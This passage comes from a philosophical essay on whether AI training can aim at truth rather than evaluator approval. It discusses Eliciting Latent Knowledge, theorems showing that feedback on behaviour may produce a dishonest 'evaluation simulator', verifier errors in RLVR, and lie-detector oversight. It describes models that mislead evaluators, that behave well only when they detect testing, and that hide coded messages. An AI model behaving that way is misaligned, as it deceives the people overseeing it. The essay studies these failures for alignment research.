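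The theft case establishes the second premise, and the third hardly needs defending, since an owner who cared only about the video would not need a diamond. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) recalls a comparison that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used against the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. A scorer's ruling is final in the game, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule as well as possible. Rewards are final in the same way, because the algorithm uses whatever number the evaluator enters. But if the evaluator's verdict were the only standard, an evaluator could never do the job badly, and there would be no point in giving evaluators more time or a better screen.

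Anyone who says that "mistaken" only means that a more careful evaluator would disagree has already conceded that the target is not the verdict of the evaluator who sets the reward. There is also an argument that no claim about approval can replace a claim about the diamond. *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth* (Olsson, 2015) reports the philosopher Pascal Engel's argument against treating "true" and "justified" as synonyms. If they were, denying a statement would be the same as saying that nobody is justified in asserting it. But "there is no Loch Ness monster" and "nobody is justified in asserting that there is one" are different claims. "The diamond is gone" and "the evaluator would not approve the answer that it is there" are also different claims, since the first is true and the second false when the robber has hacked the camera.

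As with the bug that the engineer missed, an anti-realist can accept all of this, because somebody could open the vault and look.

### Does an unrewarded fact change anything?

A training target that never enters the reward can seem to make no difference. *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (Rorty 2010, first published in 1995) gives the classic form of this objection. Rorty argues that if I doubt whether one of my beliefs is true, I can only ask whether it is adequately justified. The distinction between truth and justification therefore makes no difference to what I should do, and Rorty thinks philosophers should stop worrying about it. By the same reasoning, a developer who doubts the reporter's answer can only look for more evidence, so aiming at truth seems to add nothing to aiming at well-supported answers.

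Olsson finds a similar argument in the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that we are satisfied once we have a firm belief, true or not. According to Olsson, Peirce assumes that if we couldn't tell which of two goals we had reached, it would be more rational to adopt the less demanding one. Olsson's counterexample is a person using a pollution meter that sometimes misfires. When the meter indicates that the air is clean, they can't tell whether it is right. It doesn't follow that they should aim merely to use the meter, since the more demanding goal of finding out the truth is more likely to inspire effort.

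The appeal to inspiration may be right about scientists, but a training algorithm isn't inspired by a goal that its reward leaves out. Olsson's better point, made in passing, is that the two goals call for different methods. Systematically ignoring contrary evidence can work for people who want only a settled belief, but not for people who want a true one.

Rorty's own proposal is harder to answer, because justification also rules out ignoring evidence. But if an answer only has to be justified to the evaluators as they are, the human simulator meets that standard as well as the direct translator does, and the owner loses the diamond. If the answer must fit all the evidence, including what is inside the predictor, then Rorty's standard requires much more than approval, and his argument doesn't support making approval the target.

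The target also affects practical choices, such as which changes to the evaluator count as improvements. Tired evaluators who miss more tampering may approve more answers, and a human simulator can learn to match them just as well as it matched alert ones. We can say that the evaluators have become worse only by comparing their judgments with what happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider a change that improves the evaluator, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the cases. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. The observer would reject the operator's label, but it is the better label because the operator knows what happened.

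This scheme still doesn't guarantee a direct translator. A reporter could learn to reason like a thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. It would then miss an attack that relies on a physical effect in the camera's transistors that no human understands.

The target also affects where developers look inside the model. The predictor computes its video last, so a reporter that relies on the finished video may be reporting what a human would believe after watching it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters for using results that come late in the computation. A developer who cared only about approval would have no reason to try this, since a reporter that gives the truth and one that gives the human belief earn the same approval. The penalty can also fail, for example if a robber first doctors the camera perfectly and will then steal the diamond only if nobody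 can detect it. The predictor can then settle what people will believe before it settles whether the theft will happen, so a reporter penalised for using late results may give the human belief.

Even accurate reports about sensors can mislead people. *ELK Proposal* includes a counterexample from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In it, a system correctly shows people what several imaginary extra cameras would record. If a thief's method would fool those cameras too, people still conclude that the diamond is safe. We can call this a failure only because the question was about the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later restated the whole problem as separating cases where the diamond actually remains from cases where it only appears to.

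### Aiming at what nobody can guarantee

"Ought implies can" is the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It allows the target in the vault example, even though developers cannot be sure of reaching it. The reporter can do what the target demands because the information is in the predictor's state. The evaluator can't check the answer, but the principle doesn't require that. Witnesses, for example, ought to tell the truth even when the court has no means of detecting a lie.

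The principle applies more strongly when nobody has the information. It would be unreasonable to demand that a model correctly say whether the number of dinosaurs was odd, and a developer gains nothing by making the right answer a target.

For questions between these extremes, Olsson borrows an idea from research on how organisations set goals. A goal we can't fully attain can still be worth adopting if we can approach it. Olsson's example is Sweden's "vision zero", the long-term aim of having no deaths or serious injuries from traffic accidents. Developers can likewise aim for a reporter that is always right and count one that is right more often as progress.

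However, Swedish officials can count road deaths and see whether the number is falling, while developers cannot count the thefts from the vault that nobody noticed. Olsson lists being able to measure progress among the marks of a rational goal, and the truth about the diamond does poorly on that criterion. Thefts staged by an operator are a partial remedy, since the operator knows the answer and the evaluators do not. But they measure how well the reporter copes with human trickery, which may be a poor guide to how it would cope with plans that no human could have devised.

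### What the reporter's word "diamond" refers to

The most technical objection is that nothing in the training fixes what the reporter's words are about. The reporter has to connect "diamond" with something in the predictor's state, but the developers supply only a list of approved answers. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true on some interpretation. The interpretation can use any objects, provided there are enough of them, and a large neural network contains many numbers. If training requires only that *some* reading of those numbers makes the approved answers true, many readings will qualify, and most will have nothing to do with diamonds.

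Suppose that one number in the predictor's state tracks whether the diamond is in place and another tracks whether the predicted picture contains a diamond. In the training cases they always agree. If we take "the diamond is there" to be about the picture, every approved answer is true, and so is the human simulator's "yes" after the theft. Another reporter could predict the approved answer first and then pick any number that matches it. If we take its answer to be about that number, it would never be wrong. If answers can be made true this easily, truth doesn't seem to distinguish a good reporter from a bad one.

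This does show that "true on some reading" is a worthless target. But the owner asks the question in English and will take the answer as English, and people settled what "diamond" means by how they used the word, long before anyone trained the reporter. If a phrase book lists the word for "hospital" under "station", a traveller who uses it to ask for the station is asking for the hospital. Likewise, the reporter's "yes" after the theft is false, whatever "diamond" corresponds to inside the reporter.

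The objection is more serious for the idea of translating what the predictor has registered, because someone has to say which part of its state concerns the diamond. Christiano and colleagues don't define a model's knowledge, but they list some signs of it. One is that a feature of the computation reliably correlates with the fact, and this correlation explains why the model performs well. The devious reporter fails this test because it picks out a different number each time, none of which had to help with the prediction. The number that tracks the picture is harder to rule out. To distinguish it from the number that tracks the diamond, developers need cases where the two differ.

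*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a related result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers match parts of the network to steps of the algorithm, then check that altering a part has the effect the match predicts. If the matching rule can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. In experiments, complicated rules reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on networks with random, untrained weights. Restricting the rules, for instance to linear ones, removes the problem, but a linear rule may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. Developers therefore have to assume something about how networks store information, and they cannot get that assumption from the approved answers.

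In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and paid out $274,000. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming the counterexamples published so far, without solving the problem. Many proposals in effect restricted the readings a reporter could use, but the Center described unwanted reporters that would still satisfy the restrictions.

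| What the proposal rewards | An unwanted reporter that could also do well |
|---|---|
| Answers that vary with the predictor's state, even when the video is the same | One that uses the state as a random seed to pick any story that fits the video |
| Answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's state | One that hides a code in its phrasing, or in invented answers about things people cannot see |
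| Answers that stay plausible after someone alters the predictor's state to change one of them | One that detects the alteration and gives the answers a person would expect in the altered situation |
| Agreement with a series of increasingly careful evaluators | One that simulates an evaluator slightly better than any in the series, whom a thief can still fool |

Another proposal relied on continuity. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's switch from "gone" to "there". Developers could penalise such jumps when the predictor's state has changed only a little. This fails if the predictor stores its information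 in something like sentences, where inserting a "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it represents. The direct translator's answers would then change more abruptly than the human simulator's.

These counterexamples describe reporters that training could conceivably produce, though nobody had found one. The Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal after one plausible failure, even if the method might still work in practice. The contest is also good evidence against the charge that an uncheckable target is idle. In each counterexample, the Center rejects a reporter for hiding what happened in the vault, although the evaluator in the story would be satisfied. The Center would have had no reason to object if its target were the evaluator's approval.

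The fact is a legitimate target, but training may not reach it. The direct translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the human simulator only has to model how people reason, which is equally complicated whatever the predictor's size. A training process that favours simple reporters could therefore eventually favour the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that no method relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a solution covering the worst case is possible.

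## What feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee

Friedl and colleagues published their impossibility result in June 2026. Which kinds of training it covers depends on their exact definitions. They state these using causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what.

### No arrow from the sunshine to the reward

In a causal influence diagram, circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent (the system that decides) observes beforehand, and an arrow into a reward shows what the reward depends on.

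For the weather reporter, let Y be whether the sun was shining, M the three measurements, Q the question, D the answer and U the reward. The diagram has these arrows:

- Y → M, because sunshine affects temperature and the other measurements.
- M → D and Q → D, because the reporter sees the measurements and the question.
- M → U, Q → U and D → U, because the developers grade the answer using the same measurements.

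No arrow runs from Y to U. The developers would have to observe the sunshine to add one.

The diagram can also represent a change of circumstances, as a new probability distribution σ for some of the variables. Temperatures in the training reports might average 10°C, with a standard deviation of 5°C, while reports from a hotter country average 20°C. Or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". The developers can train on a set S of these distributions, which is usually much smaller than the set of all those that could occur.

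Write Pa(D) for everything with an arrow into D. The definitions are then:

- A variable is *latent* at D if it is not in Pa(D). Sunshine is latent for the reporter, and for the developers too.
- An answer D = y is *honest* if Pr_A(Y = y | Pa(D)) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | Pa(D)) for every alternative y′, where Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities.
- An agent is *robustly capable* if, for every distribution σ, it follows a policy (a rule for choosing answers) that earns the highest possible expected reward. It is robustly capable on S if this holds for every σ in S.
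- An agent is an *evaluation simulator* if it always answers with the evaluator's best guess, the y for which Pr(Y = y | Pa(E)) is highest. Here Pa(E) is what the evaluator observes.

Suppose the gauge is jammed and the reward depends on the actual wind, which the developers check at another weather station. To be robustly capable, the reporter must stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

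### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 gives the encouraging result that if an agent is capable enough and its observations settle Y, then its honest answers about Y are exactly the true ones.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, the referee makes an honest but false call, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed and overrules a correct report. This call is also honest but false, but here the fault lies in the referee's beliefs.

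The proof builds on an earlier theorem by two of the co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that an agent that does well under every change of circumstances must have an accurate causal model of its environment. If the agent's expected reward is never more than δ below that of the best policy, its probability for each value of Y differs from the correct probability by at most a constant times δ. If the observations determine Y, the correct probability of the true value is 1. An agent whose error is below one half then gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is true.

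The proof's first condition requires observations that make the true value certain. Linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time don't meet it, and neither do three measurements that only make sunshine likely. Even without that certainty, an agent rewarded for true answers will expect to do best by giving its honest best guess, but someone has to know the true answers to reward them.

### A thousand easy snippets and two hundred hard ones

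The code-review example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when the evaluator doesn't always know whether the code works. Suppose a model can tell perfectly whether a piece of code works and predict perfectly what the engineer will say about it. It could then follow either the truthful policy or the evaluation simulator's.

| Invented case | Truthful policy | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
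| Reward on 1,000 easy training snippets, all judged correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right answers on 200 hard snippets, with the engineer wrong on 60 | 200 | 140 |
| Reward if the engineer graded those 200 | 140 | 200 |
| Average reward in training if 5% of labels are wrong in a learnable way | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The first two rows illustrate Theorem 5.2. By this theorem, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator.

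To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two reward functions. One rewards the most probable answer, and the other rewards the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right on S, so the same policies are optimal there under both functions. The optimal policies differ on some distribution outside S where the evaluator errs. An agent that always aims for the evaluator's answer therefore makes no mistakes in training but gets the hard cases wrong, and a training strategy that might output any capable agent might output this one.

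The training scores provide no evidence about which policy the model has learned. A developer who thought the truthful policy was 70 per cent likely before seeing a score of 1,000 out of 1,000 should still think it 70 per cent likely afterwards, because both policies would produce that score. The third row is more worrying because having the engineer grade the hard snippets would push the model towards the wrong policy.

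Theorem 5.1 covers mistakes made during training. Suppose the engineer always passes code that fails only on an empty list, and this accounts for 5 per cent of the training snippets. The mistake is *learnable*, which means that, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

the y with the highest Pr(E = y | Pa(D)) ≠ the y with the highest Pr(Y = y | Pa(D)).

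The reward is 1 when D = E, so the best policy gives the most likely verdict. A capable agent has an accurate model of the world, so it believes something other than that verdict. Theorem 5.1 implies that *every* robustly capable agent is then dishonest, whereas Theorem 5.2 implies only that an agent may be.

It matters that the agent can predict the mistakes. If the engineer mislabelled a random 5 per cent of the snippets, the truth would still be the best prediction of every label, so both policies would give the same answers and average 0.95.

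The proof of Theorem 5.1 relies on the result behind Theorem 4.1, which requires observations that determine Y, but Theorem 5.1 doesn't list this condition. This small gap looks repairable because the bound on the agent's errors holds even when the observations leave Y uncertain. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore still identify the most likely answer unless two answers are almost tied.

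### How much the assumptions do

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues apply the result to every training strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour. Theorem 5.2 is narrower because it also requires the strategy to be indifferent. They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either.

If we assume that training may output any capable agent, then it may output the evaluation simulator, as long as the simulator is capable. The main step of the proof is showing that the simulator counts as capable.

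A training strategy that uses only feedback about behaviour is not necessarily indifferent between policies with the same score, because the training algorithm may find one more easily than another. The theorem puts no limit on how complicated an agent can be, so under its assumptions a short rule and an extremely long one are equally possible outputs. If developers knew that their algorithm favoured simple policies, and that the truthful policy was the simpler one, the theorem would not apply to them.

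The phrase "for all the developers know" also limits the conclusion. Training might produce an honest model every time, even if no one could show in advance that it would. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how likely a simulator is.

Other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is: the agent and the developers share variables, and every question clearly names one of them. A real model might have nothing inside it that corresponds to "sunshine", and then it would be unclear what an honest answer was. Dropping the assumption of shared variables seems unlikely to help developers.

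Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answer does not affect anything else that the reward depends on, so the evaluator must reach a verdict independently of the answer. The theorems therefore do not cover an agent that changes the evaluator's mind by arguing for its answer, which is a concern when the answer is a long safety assessment.

### Errors that the training record cannot reveal

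Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers cannot in general discover from the training data which verdicts were wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code, that gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. The check can accept wrong answers. For example, models asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples often just list the label of each example, and the check accepts this because it tests only whether those labels are right.

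Moya and colleagues assume that the check accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. They imagine a training record that contains every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. The check gives the same verdicts in a world where all the accepted answers are correct as in one where some are not, so training runs the same way and the records have the same probability distribution. No monitor that uses only the record can tell the two worlds apart.

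We can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Suppose snippets A and B both pass the tests and exactly one of them is faulty. The record is the same whether the faulty one is A or B. A correction that makes the model produce fewer answers like A removes errors if A is faulty, but removes correct answers if B is. Moya and colleagues conclude that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers.

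Looking inside the model does not solve the problem by itself, since the record already includes the model's parameters. Developers also need a reason to think that some internal feature correlates with the facts, or true labels that show it does. Moya and colleagues obtain such labels from audits, in which a trusted check reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

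Audits would work well in the code example. Suppose a senior engineer who finds every fault checks 10 of the 200 hard snippets, chosen at random. The sample has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of the 60 snippets that the first engineer gets wrong, and the evaluation simulator would fail on it. But if the developers then train on the senior engineer's labels, the model could learn to simulate the senior engineer. Audits are also impossible when nobody is better placed than the evaluator.

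Testing the finished model has a similar limit. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers models that can detect signs that they are being tested. Passing a finite set of tests then shows only that a model belongs to a class of models that behave well under those tests. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt made clear that it was an evaluation, and the model's behaviour changed when the prompt only implied this. The result limits what tests can establish, but it doesn't imply that they are useless.

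### Would learning favour the truthful policy?

A bias in the learning algorithm is one way to avoid the conclusion of Theorem 5.2. All learning from examples depends on such a bias, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, because logic alone does not connect the data a model has seen to the data it hasn't. The lack of a guarantee is therefore not specific to honesty. Image classifiers lack one too, yet they often work on new photographs. For honesty, the outcome depends on whether the bias favours the truth or the evaluator's verdict.

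Simplicity is the usual reason given for expecting training to favour the truthful policy over the simulator, but the theory behind it is incomplete. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports that classical learning theory proves a connection between good generalisation and the simplicity of a whole *class* of models, but that no such proof is known for the simplicity of an individual model. Even with one, developers would have to show that the truthful policy is simpler than the simulator, and for a very large model it may not be.

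An experiment by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, comes close to the situation in the theorem. They gave language models a few obvious claims labelled true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The labels fit both "is true" and "sounds true". They then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pre-training went on, the models switched back and forth between following the truth and following what sounded true. Larger models did better overall but still switched on harder tasks. This is evidence that pre-training alone does not produce a stable bias towards truth.

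Learnable mistakes look even harder to overcome this way. In a controlled experiment, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found that the training objective did not filter out errors consistent with one another. An engineer who always overlooks empty lists would make errors of this kind.

Developers could instead try to bias training towards truthful reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that work with many different models. A truthful reporter depends on where its model stores each fact, so it would produce gibberish if attached to a model with a different internal layout. A simulator needs only the evidence that people see, so it would work with many models and be penalised. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected model and producing gibberish otherwise.

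### Evidence from inside the model

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, with labels that showed which responses were deceptive. The classifier then screened the pairs of truthful and deceptive responses used in training. Responses it flagged went to a simulated expert, and the rest went to a simulated cheap labeller that lies could fool. The cheap labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time.

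When the detector was set to catch 99 per cent of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14 per cent for one with 405 billion. This is encouraging, because a method that got worse with scale would be of little use on the strongest models. But when the detector's training data differed from the task data, false alarms could rise to impractical levels. *Did you lie?* (2026) adds that detectors can perform much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

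The theorem does not apply to the experiment because the reward no longer depends on behaviour alone. But the experiment also relied on true labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues knew which responses were lies because the facts were in the prompt. If people could label only the lies they recognised, a detector might learn to pick out recognisable lies, and so it too might track the evaluator's verdict instead of the truth.

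Two other proposals change what the model learns to produce. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on the judgements of evaluators of varying quality, telling it which standard applies, and then asks for an ideal evaluator's answer. The training data contains no examples of the ideal standard, so this too depends on how the model generalises. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires a model to state its hidden assumptions in ordinary language and penalises it for giving them inconsistent probabilities. The paper claims only a partial solution, which covers knowledge that the model can put into words. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems of this type, which predict but don't pursue goals.

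### The theorem and Dummett's argument

The theorem of Friedl and colleagues has a similar starting point to Dummett's manifestation argument, though they do not discuss Dummett and the comparison is an interpretation. *Feasible constructivism* (2026) quotes Dummett as holding that we can learn the meanings of mathematical statements only "by a training in their use". Suppose adults correct a child's use of "true" only in cases they can check. The child could take the word to mean either "true" or "what someone could verify", since both fit the lessons. Likewise, the 1,000 easy snippets fit both the truthful policy and the evaluation simulator.

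Dummett argues that if a supposed truth condition could never make a difference to what speakers do, it cannot be part of what they understand. The theorem instead assumes that the two readings differ in fact. Its diagram gives Y a value for every snippet, and on 60 of the hard ones that value differs from the engineer's verdict. Without those values, none of the simulator's answers would count as mistakes. A realist therefore cannot use the theorem against Dummett, because it assumes what he disputes.

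Dummett would have no reason to dispute it for the code, because someone could run the faulty code on an empty list. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) quotes an early paper in which he lets us say that a statement must be true or false if we could, in a finite time, put ourselves in a position to justify asserting or denying it. Whether it was sunny yesterday is a harder case, because nobody can go back and look. *On Time chez Dummett* (2014) gives the similar example of whether it rained on the battlefield of Hastings eleven days before the battle. Dummett's later criterion, on which a statement is true if someone could have verified it, allows for facts about weather that somebody could have seen. The dispute becomes serious when Y is something like whether the number of dinosaurs was odd. A developer who puts that in the diagram and gives it a value has sided with the realist.

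The truthful policy and the simulator give different answers about the 60 snippets, so the difference between them shows in use, though not in the training sample. Dummett's principle concerns everything speakers could do, and his target is a difference that would never show in use. In this respect, the theorem is closer to his acquisition argument, which is about what a learner can get from a limited set of lessons.

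*Meaning in Classical Mathematics* (2011) reports an objection by the philosopher Alan Weir that applies to both cases. Weir objects that Dummett assumes people cannot learn anything that goes far beyond the experience they learn it from. A learner with the right bias can do so. A child who already expects hidden objects to go on existing might arrive at the realist's idea of truth from ordinary lessons, and a model with a suitable bias might arrive at the truthful policy from the 1,000 easy snippets. The realist can answer the acquisition argument by showing only that such a learner is possible, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to show that the model is such a learner.

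## Truth as the verdict of an ideal evaluator

A developer who cannot guarantee true answers might aim for the answers that evaluators would give if they had more evidence, more time and better judgement. This seems more modest because it concerns what people would think rather than facts that nobody can check. Some pragmatist philosophers, who explain concepts by their role in practice, have gone further and claimed that truth is nothing more than what such evaluators would conclude.

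### Three definitions

Charles Peirce gave the best-known definition in his 1878 essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (reprinted 2004). He defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and reality as whatever that opinion is about. In *Truth and Reality*, Hookway recounts Peirce's example of people measuring the speed of light by different methods. Their results may differ at first but move towards a single value as each person refines their method.

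The same essay describes a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and stays there until it burns up. Peirce held that hard and soft things do not differ at all until someone tests them, which makes it hard to say that this diamond was hard. The version that philosophers now call Peircean avoids this problem by using "would". Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, states it roughly as follows, while doubting that Peirce ever defended exactly this view:

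P is true if and only if anyone who investigated P under epistemically ideal conditions would believe it.

Epistemically ideal conditions are those in which evidence and reasoning are as good as they could be. Peirce became more cautious. According to Hookway, he wrote in 1896 that investigators hope their question has one destined answer but may not be confident that it does. When he planned to republish the essay in 1903, he changed "fully persuaded" to "animated by the cheerful hope". The hope that inquiry will settle a question is a good reason to investigate, but it does not define what makes the answer true.

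Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) calls a statement true if it would be justified under epistemically ideal conditions. Putnam compared these conditions to frictionless surfaces. We cannot attain them, and we cannot even be certain of having come close enough. In 1990 he denied that any single set of conditions is ideal for every question. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, a person should be in the study, in good light, with working eyes and a clear head. This suggests a more local definition:

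P is true if and only if anyone who appraised P under conditions good enough for judging P in particular would believe it.

Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, offers a third definition, which needs no ideal conditions. It starts from ordinary warrant, meaning grounds good enough to justify an assertion. A statement is *superassertible* if and only if

- someone has, or could obtain, a warrant for it, and
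- some warrant for it would survive any amount of scrutiny of where it came from and any amount of further or better information.

Putnam gave up his definition in the early 1990s. In lectures published in 1994, he discussed Lizzie Borden, whom prosecutors accused of killing her parents. He said the accusation may be true even if we can never establish it for certain, and all that would make it true is that she killed them. He asked whether anyone had ever thought that every killer could be recognised as one.

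### A judge with no opinion

Truth cannot be the same as justification by our current evidence. Wright shows this with the principle that "not P" is true exactly when P is not true. If we replace "true" with "justified", the principle fails, because neither "Socrates sneezed" nor "Socrates did not sneeze" is currently justified.

A similar argument counts against defining truth by what ideal judges would believe. Suppose that even ideal judges would have no evidence about the sneeze. They would not believe that Socrates sneezed, so on Peirce's or Putnam's definition it is not true that he did. It is then true that he did not, so the ideal judges would believe that he did not, even though we supposed that they had no evidence. Wright's solution is to use intuitionistic logic, which does not require us to assume that the judges either would or would not have evidence for a given claim. The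 drawback, as with the coins in the jar, is that nobody can then say that a particular question lacks evidence on both sides.

A developer could let the ideal judge answer "no verdict". This is sensible, but it gives up the definition of truth as the judge's verdict, at least for anyone who thinks that Socrates either sneezed or didn't.

### From a definition to a training target

Each definition gives a target of the same form: *answer as evaluator E would after improvement I*.

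| Definition | Evaluator E | Improvement I | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | Anyone who investigates the question | Inquiry continues until opinion settles for good | How anyone could know that it had |
| Putnam | A competent judge of this particular question | Conditions good enough for judging it | What counts as good enough |
| Wright | An ordinary careful investigator | Further scrutiny and information, all of which the answer must survive | Which additions to try, since nobody can try them all |

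Friedl and colleagues' theorem still applies after this change of target. The reward cannot depend on the verdict the developers would reach after ten more years of study, because they have not done that study.

The developers also have to specify how the evaluator is improved. Suppose they want an engineer's ideal verdict on whether a large program ever leaks passwords. They must decide whether the engineer sees only the source code or also records of the program running, and whether the engineer has a week or a year to study them. Training in cryptography would help, but ten years as a security specialist might also change what the engineer counts as a leak. An AI assistant could find faults the engineer would miss, but if it is the model being trained, it could also persuade the engineer to give the wrong verdict.

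Two engineers with the same improvements might still disagree. Putnam required that ideal conditions never justify both a statement and its negation, but this provides no way to reach agreement. Hookway points out that investigators who start from faulty background knowledge may never recover, however careful they are. The developers therefore need a rule for disagreement, such as following the majority, reporting the split or giving no verdict. The rule they choose will affect which answers they reward.

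A useful specification has to describe the improvements to the engineer without mentioning correctness, so the improved engineer might still be wrong. If the improvements were defined as whatever would make the engineer right, the target would simply be the truth. Wright notes that even the most extreme realist could accept a definition of truth that relied on conditions of this kind.

Amplification and debate are attempts to approximate an improved judge by giving a real one help from AI. In amplification, AI assistants help a person judge questions they could not judge alone. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large code change. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value, and the two sides narrow their dispute to which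 version of a library is in use, which the judge can check without understanding the rest. The paper's mathematics treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and counts an answer as correct if it has a proof that is valid given the oracle's replies. The paper's guarantees therefore concern what follows from human judgements, whether or not those judgements are true. In earlier forms of debate, a dishonest debater could split an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent could not find the flaw. In the new protocol, a prover breaks its argument into subclaims, an estimator gives each a probability, and the prover must say which probability is wrong and in which direction. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments whose conclusion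 would change with tiny changes in those probabilities, unless the prover can find an argument that is less sensitive to them.

### Lost and misleading evidence

Whether Caesar sneezed three times on the day he first crossed to England surely depends on what happened in Gaul some two thousand years ago. Putnam objected that on Peirce's view it depends instead on future evidence, and the ideal judge has no opinion if none turns up.

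The judge could also be wrong. Suppose that the only record is a letter in which one of Caesar's officers invented three sneezes as a joke, and that no further information will ever cast doubt on it. "Caesar sneezed three times" may then be superassertible and false. Wright concedes that the evidence for a superassertible statement may always be weak. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, adds that many tests may not give the right result even under ideal conditions. Wright replies that examples of undetectable truth or error show only that superassertibility is not truth for subjects where the evidence may not reveal the truth. This is fair, but the past seems to be such a subject.

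Wright gives a better reply in his paper on Putnam. The best position for judging what Borden did was that of a witness, or of Borden herself, and the definition doesn't require that we be able to reach that position. A witness could give an answer and wouldn't be misled by the loss of documents. This reply works as philosophy, and it resembles Dummett's later criterion for past events. But "answer as a witness would have" is little use as a training target, because the developer has no witness's verdict to compare the model's answers with, and the model can predict what a witness would have seen only by working out what happened.

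### When judging changes the answer

Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain computer file, and the only record of who has opened it is inside the file. Someone asks a model, "Has anyone ever opened this file?" The true answer is no. An ideal evaluator would open the file to check, and would then correctly answer yes, so a model that gives the ideal evaluator's answer will be wrong.

This is an example of the *conditional fallacy*, the mistake of defining a plain fact by what would happen in circumstances that might change that fact. Fitch's unknowable conjunctions create the same problem. Alvin Plantinga used a related argument in 1982 against defining truth as what ideal judges would believe, and Wright (1998) discusses this objection in *Truth*. Let Q be the statement that ideal conditions hold.

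1. By definition, it is necessary that any statement P is true if and only if ideal judges would believe P if Q held.
2. Suppose that Q could hold without the judges believing Q. In that situation Q would be true although the judges did not believe it, which contradicts step 1.
3. So, necessarily, if Q holds, the judges believe Q.
4. It follows that if Q held, the judges would believe Q.
5. By the definition, Q is therefore true, so ideal conditions already obtain.

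Nobody believes this conclusion, but Putnam's local conditions may not avoid it, since being in the study in daylight with a clear head also seems good enough for judging whether one is in those conditions. The same five steps would then prove that someone is in the study now.

Wright repairs the definition by moving the condition to the front:

If someone appraised P under good enough conditions, then P would be true if and only if they believed it.

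He compares this with the case of an omniscient being. If there were one, it would believe exactly the truths that held *in that case*, but we can't use this to prove that it exists. The repaired principle also holds for the file, since if someone opened it, "someone has opened this file" would be both true and believed. But the principle doesn't settle what is true of a file that nobody opens, which was the question. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the evaluator, "Had anyone opened it before you did?", but this doesn't help with the prediction that nobody will ever open it.

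### Does the verdict make the answer true?

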